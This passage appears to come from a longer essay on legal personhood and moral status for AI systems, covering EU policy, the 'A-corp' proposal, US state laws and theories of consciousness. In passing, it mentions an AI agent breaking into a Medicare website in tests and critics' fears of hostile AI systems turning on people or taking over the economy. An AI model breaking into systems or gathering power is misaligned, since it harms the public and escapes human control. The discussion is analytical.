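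*Operational Agency* (2026) records that the Commission didn't adopt the proposal, and that in 2019 its expert group advised against giving AI a separate legal personality. In October 2020 the Parliament itself abandoned the idea, stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since extended its product liability law to software, so victims can claim from the manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the new rules.

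The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed electronic persons in a 2017 article. If a manufacturer registered each of its driverless cars as a person and one of them injured someone, the manufacturer could say that the car should pay, even though the car would own nothing. Bryson is also wary of giving AI systems practical powers. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) describes experienced builders of such systems as horrified when users give passwords and credit cards to software that nobody has validated.

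List replies that legal personhood wouldn't excuse the people behind an AI system any more than a company's personhood excuses its directors. He is right about blame, but less so about money. If a company owes $10 million and has $1 million, its shareholders normally don't have to pay the other $9 million. An AI person with no assets would be an extreme case of the same problem. Lawmakers could address it by requiring every AI person to hold assets or insurance, so Bryson's objection is a reason to reject only AI persons without adequate funds.

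Chesterman thinks the comparison with companies also fails because we can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings, while even an AI system's makers may not understand what it did. But he understates how hard it can be to assign responsibility within a company. Investigators traced every fault on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to somebody, yet found no individual whose fault was proportionate to the deaths.

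He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He would prefer laws that require traceable code, human oversight and money set aside for victims. He also points out that software already makes contracts for people, because laws such as America's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognise those contracts without treating the software as a person. This arrangement seems sufficient for an online shop.

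*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) defends limited personhood as a practical tool and argues that it doesn't require consciousness, since trusts and corporations have legal standing without it. This removes one objection, but lawmakers still need a reason to create such persons when existing law is enough. Chesterman himself accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if the need arose, as long as any limit on liability was transparent.

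### A bundle that lawmakers can divide

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations, some that the entity owes to others and some that others owe to it. The paper argues that asking whether an AI system is a person is too blunt, because a society can divide the bundle and assign different parts to different entities.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* uses a ship as the model for an ownerless AI agent that causes harm. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner is abroad or can't be found. The paper uses a river with legal protection as the model for an AI "elder", which people feel a duty to care for as it cares for them. Leibo and colleagues also warn that companies may design AI systems to exploit our social instincts. A company might then cite its customers'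 attachment to a chatbot as a reason to protect it.

Dividing the bundle of rights and duties lets lawmakers make an AI agent pay for damage without giving it a right to campaign in elections. But some parts are hard to separate. Suing a ship works because the ship is valuable and a court can hold it in port. An ownerless AI agent might have only cryptocurrency in a wallet that no court can open. To make it pay, the law would have to ensure that it owned property a court could seize. The agent, or someone acting for it, would then have to be able to go to court, because otherwise others could cheat it out of that property.

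### A company that AI systems run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. The A-corp is meant to connect each AI system's actions to a human who may be held responsible for them, and to sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that courts have something to penalise. The second task is hard because it is often unclear whether several copies of a model are one agent or many.

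Suppose a woman wants AI systems to run a travel business. The scheme would work like this:

1. She sets up an A-corp, and a public register records her as its owner. The A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits in its own name.
2. She gives an AI manager a private digital key. In law, the company has done something only if the act carries a valid signature from that key or from a permission based on it.
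3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. One may compare fares but not buy tickets, while another may spend up to $100. The manager can cancel a token at any time.
4. When one of these systems tries to book a flight, the airline's software checks its signature and its limits against the register. A booking over the limit fails, like a card payment over the card's limit.
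5. If the company breaks a contract or injures someone, the victim sues it and collects from its assets. The owner normally loses only what she put in, but courts can reach her own money if, for example, she used the company for fraud or left it with too little capital.
6. The manager needs the company's money to buy computing power and pursue its goals, so damages get in its way. It also has a reason to give wide powers only to systems that share its goals, because the company can't disown anything they sign.
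7. Managers that trust the wrong systems run out of money, and their companies close. Over time, the surviving companies should each behave like one agent with stable goals.
8. The law eventually requires AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and requires businesses to check their credentials. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary use to be enough, since fraudsters prefer to stay anonymous.

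The scheme's main advantage is that a court can hold an A-corp liable without deciding how many agents it contains, such as whether seventeen copies of a model are one agent or seventeen. Every A-corp also has a human owner whom the authorities can find, unlike the memberless companies that worried LoPucki.

Identifying AI agents by their A-corp credentials works better for purchases than for break-ins. The agent that entered the Medicare website presented no credentials, and an intruding agent that had an A-corp would have no reason to reveal it. Investigators would need another way to trace the agent, and the most promising is through computing power, which Arbel and colleagues also see as a point of control. If data centres rented machines only to registered A-corps, investigators who found the machine behind an attack could use the registration to find the owner.

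The financial incentives work only if an AI manager cares about the company's future. The most serious attack in AISI's tests was over within two days, while a lawsuit can take years. An agent that wants only to finish its current task loses nothing if its company pays damages later. Closing badly run companies would eventually favour managers that look further ahead, but only after those companies had done some harm. Arbel and colleagues also concede that an owner could take all the profits and wind up the company, which would leave the manager with little reason to make it prosper.

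Under limited liability, an A-corp with $5,000 loses the same $5,000 whether it causes $10,000 of harm or $10 million, so its manager has no extra financial reason to avoid the larger harm. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they would change it if it worked badly. Compulsory insurance, which List suggests for high-stakes systems, would help if the premiums rose with the risk.

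Some critics fear that A-corps would give hostile AI systems the resources to turn on us, or let AI systems gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could confiscate an A-corp's property, governments could tax it, and people could still vote. Confiscation and taxes are good answers as long as the state is stronger than the companies. The answer about voting assumes that people would keep real political power after losing their economic importance, which Kulveit and his co-authors doubt.

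### States that have ruled it out

The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have preemptively passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment.

Newer bills go into more detail. The 2025 Ohio bill that would keep AI systems off company boards would also declare them "nonsentient", bar them from owning property or marrying, and hold people responsible for harm the systems cause. Missouri legislators proposed much the same rules that year, and a 2026 Oklahoma bill would also deny AI personhood.

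A law like Idaho's might not affect A-corps, because the legal person would be a company with a human owner. Ohio's bill would block them, since it bars AI systems from managing companies. Legislators can tell courts to treat AI systems as nonsentient, but that doesn't determine whether the systems are sentient. If an AI system became conscious, such a law could stop a court from considering the evidence until legislators changed the law.

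### Why consciousness might matter

An A-corp's rights would all be derivative. This does not settle whether a company or an AI system could matter in itself, so that we could wrong it.

List first considers the idea that moral status depends on an entity's abilities as an agent. In that case, a company or AI system that could reason and plan as well as a person would deserve the same rights as a person. To avoid this conclusion, he looks for something that people have and companies lack. Membership in the human species meets this condition, but he rejects it as arbitrary, partly because it excludes the great apes.

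List treats phenomenal consciousness, or at least the potential for it, as a necessary condition for an entity to matter in itself, though perhaps not a sufficient one. Babies and coma patients who may recover meet this condition, cats may meet it, and firms do not.

This argument is weak because List chooses consciousness as the criterion partly to get the verdicts he wants. A better argument is that nothing seems to be at stake for an entity that has no experiences. For example, a firm doesn't suffer when it goes bankrupt, though its staff may.

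*AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues that some AI agents may have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious, because on some theories an agent's life goes well if it gets what it wants. A similar argument would apply to companies. If firms really have goals, a regulator who blocked a merger would harm the firm itself and would have to weigh that harm against the interests of its customers. Few people would accept that, so consciousness still seems the better test for moral status, though we would then have to find out what is conscious.

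### Measuring integration

List relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together carry information that they wouldn't carry separately. A camera's sensor records a lot of information with its millions of light detectors, but the detectors don't affect one another. If someone cut the sensor in half and both halves kept working, each would record exactly what it did before. Separating the two halves of a brain, by contrast, would change what both of them did.

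In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) uses the theory to argue tentatively that group agents aren't conscious. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, while speech between people carries about 39 bits of information a second. Even with email, an office is therefore much less integrated than a single human brain.

In his 2021 paper, List applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks ordinary computers lack the necessary integration but brain-like ones might have it, and he mentions a European project to simulate a human brain. That example doesn't fit Tononi's theory well, because the theory ties consciousness to how the physical machine is connected, whatever program it runs. Tononi and Christof Koch hold that an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would experience next to nothing. Language models are neural networks only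 in their software and run on ordinary chips, so under this theory they would not be conscious however capable they became.

The theory is also controversial, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. Many functionalists think consciousness depends on what a system does, in which case the right software might be enough. Whether List's doubts about conscious AI are justified therefore depends heavily on which theory is correct.

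### Could the United States be conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialism is the view that everything is physical, including minds. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If materialism is true, we are conscious because of how our matter is organised and what it does.
2. It would be mere prejudice to insist that conscious beings must be built like us. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent, squid-like aliens whose brains are spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light. If they talked and behaved as intelligently as we do, we would think them conscious.
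3. The United States is also a physical thing with separate parts. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and together they protect its borders, respond to threats and issue statements about its intentions.
4. A materialist who accepts that the aliens are conscious therefore has no good reason to deny that the United States is.

Schwitzgebel doesn't insist that the country is conscious. Readers could take his argument as a reason to doubt materialism, or to expect the truth about consciousness to be strange.

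The comparison works only if the United States is organised in a similar enough way to the aliens. Their limbs share one brain and exchange signals as fast as our brains do. If each limb had its own opinions and sent the others a few words a minute, we would be more likely to see a group of animals than a single animal. List can say that the United States is much more like that group.

But integrated information theory sets no minimum level of integration for consciousness, so even a slightly integrated system could be slightly conscious. Tononi rules out conscious countries by adding that when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious, and people are more integrated than countries.

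Tononi's principle has an odd consequence in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Suppose tiny spaceships gradually replaced the particles in your body, and their crews steered them to behave exactly as the particles had. You would talk and act as before, so it is natural to think you would still be conscious. But if each crew member's brain were more integrated than yours, the principle would imply that you weren't. Materialists who reject that result need another reason to think that the United States isn't conscious.

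### Feeling on a company's behalf

A company might have feelings in a more ordinary way, through its members. The argument for this starts from a view like Thompson's, that the purpose of blame is to make wrongdoers feel guilt or remorse. On this view, a company can deserve blame only if it can feel them.

A company's members can feel remorse on its behalf. Suppose a hospital has hidden a series of surgical deaths, and its new director feels that "we did wrong". She had no part in it, so she has no personal guilt, but her role leads her to feel remorse from the hospital's point of view. On this argument, the remorse belongs to the hospital.

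The hospital could then have other feelings. Its spokeswoman might privately think that league tables are nonsense but feel humiliated on its behalf when it comes last in one. If the capacity to feel gives an entity moral rights, the hospital may have a right not to be humiliated for no reason. It wouldn't gain a right to vote, because political rights depend on human dignity and equality, which these feelings don't give it.

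An obvious objection is that only the spokeswoman feels anything. A defender can reply that humiliation also involves judging that the league table matters, and that this judgment is the hospital's, not hers. That may make the emotion the hospital's, but she is the one it hurts. If nobody felt anything, the hospital's judgment about league tables would give us no reason to spare it humiliation. We can protect her from cruelty at work without giving the hospital a moral right.

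List has a harder time dismissing the claim that blame requires remorse. He expects that some AI systems may become moral agents that don't matter in themselves. But if blame does require remorse, an AI system could deserve blame only if it could also feel, and we might then owe it some consideration. His best reply is that holding an agent responsible has other purposes, such as getting it to compensate victims and change how it acts. For example, a ferry company can pay victims' families and fit warning lights without feeling remorse.
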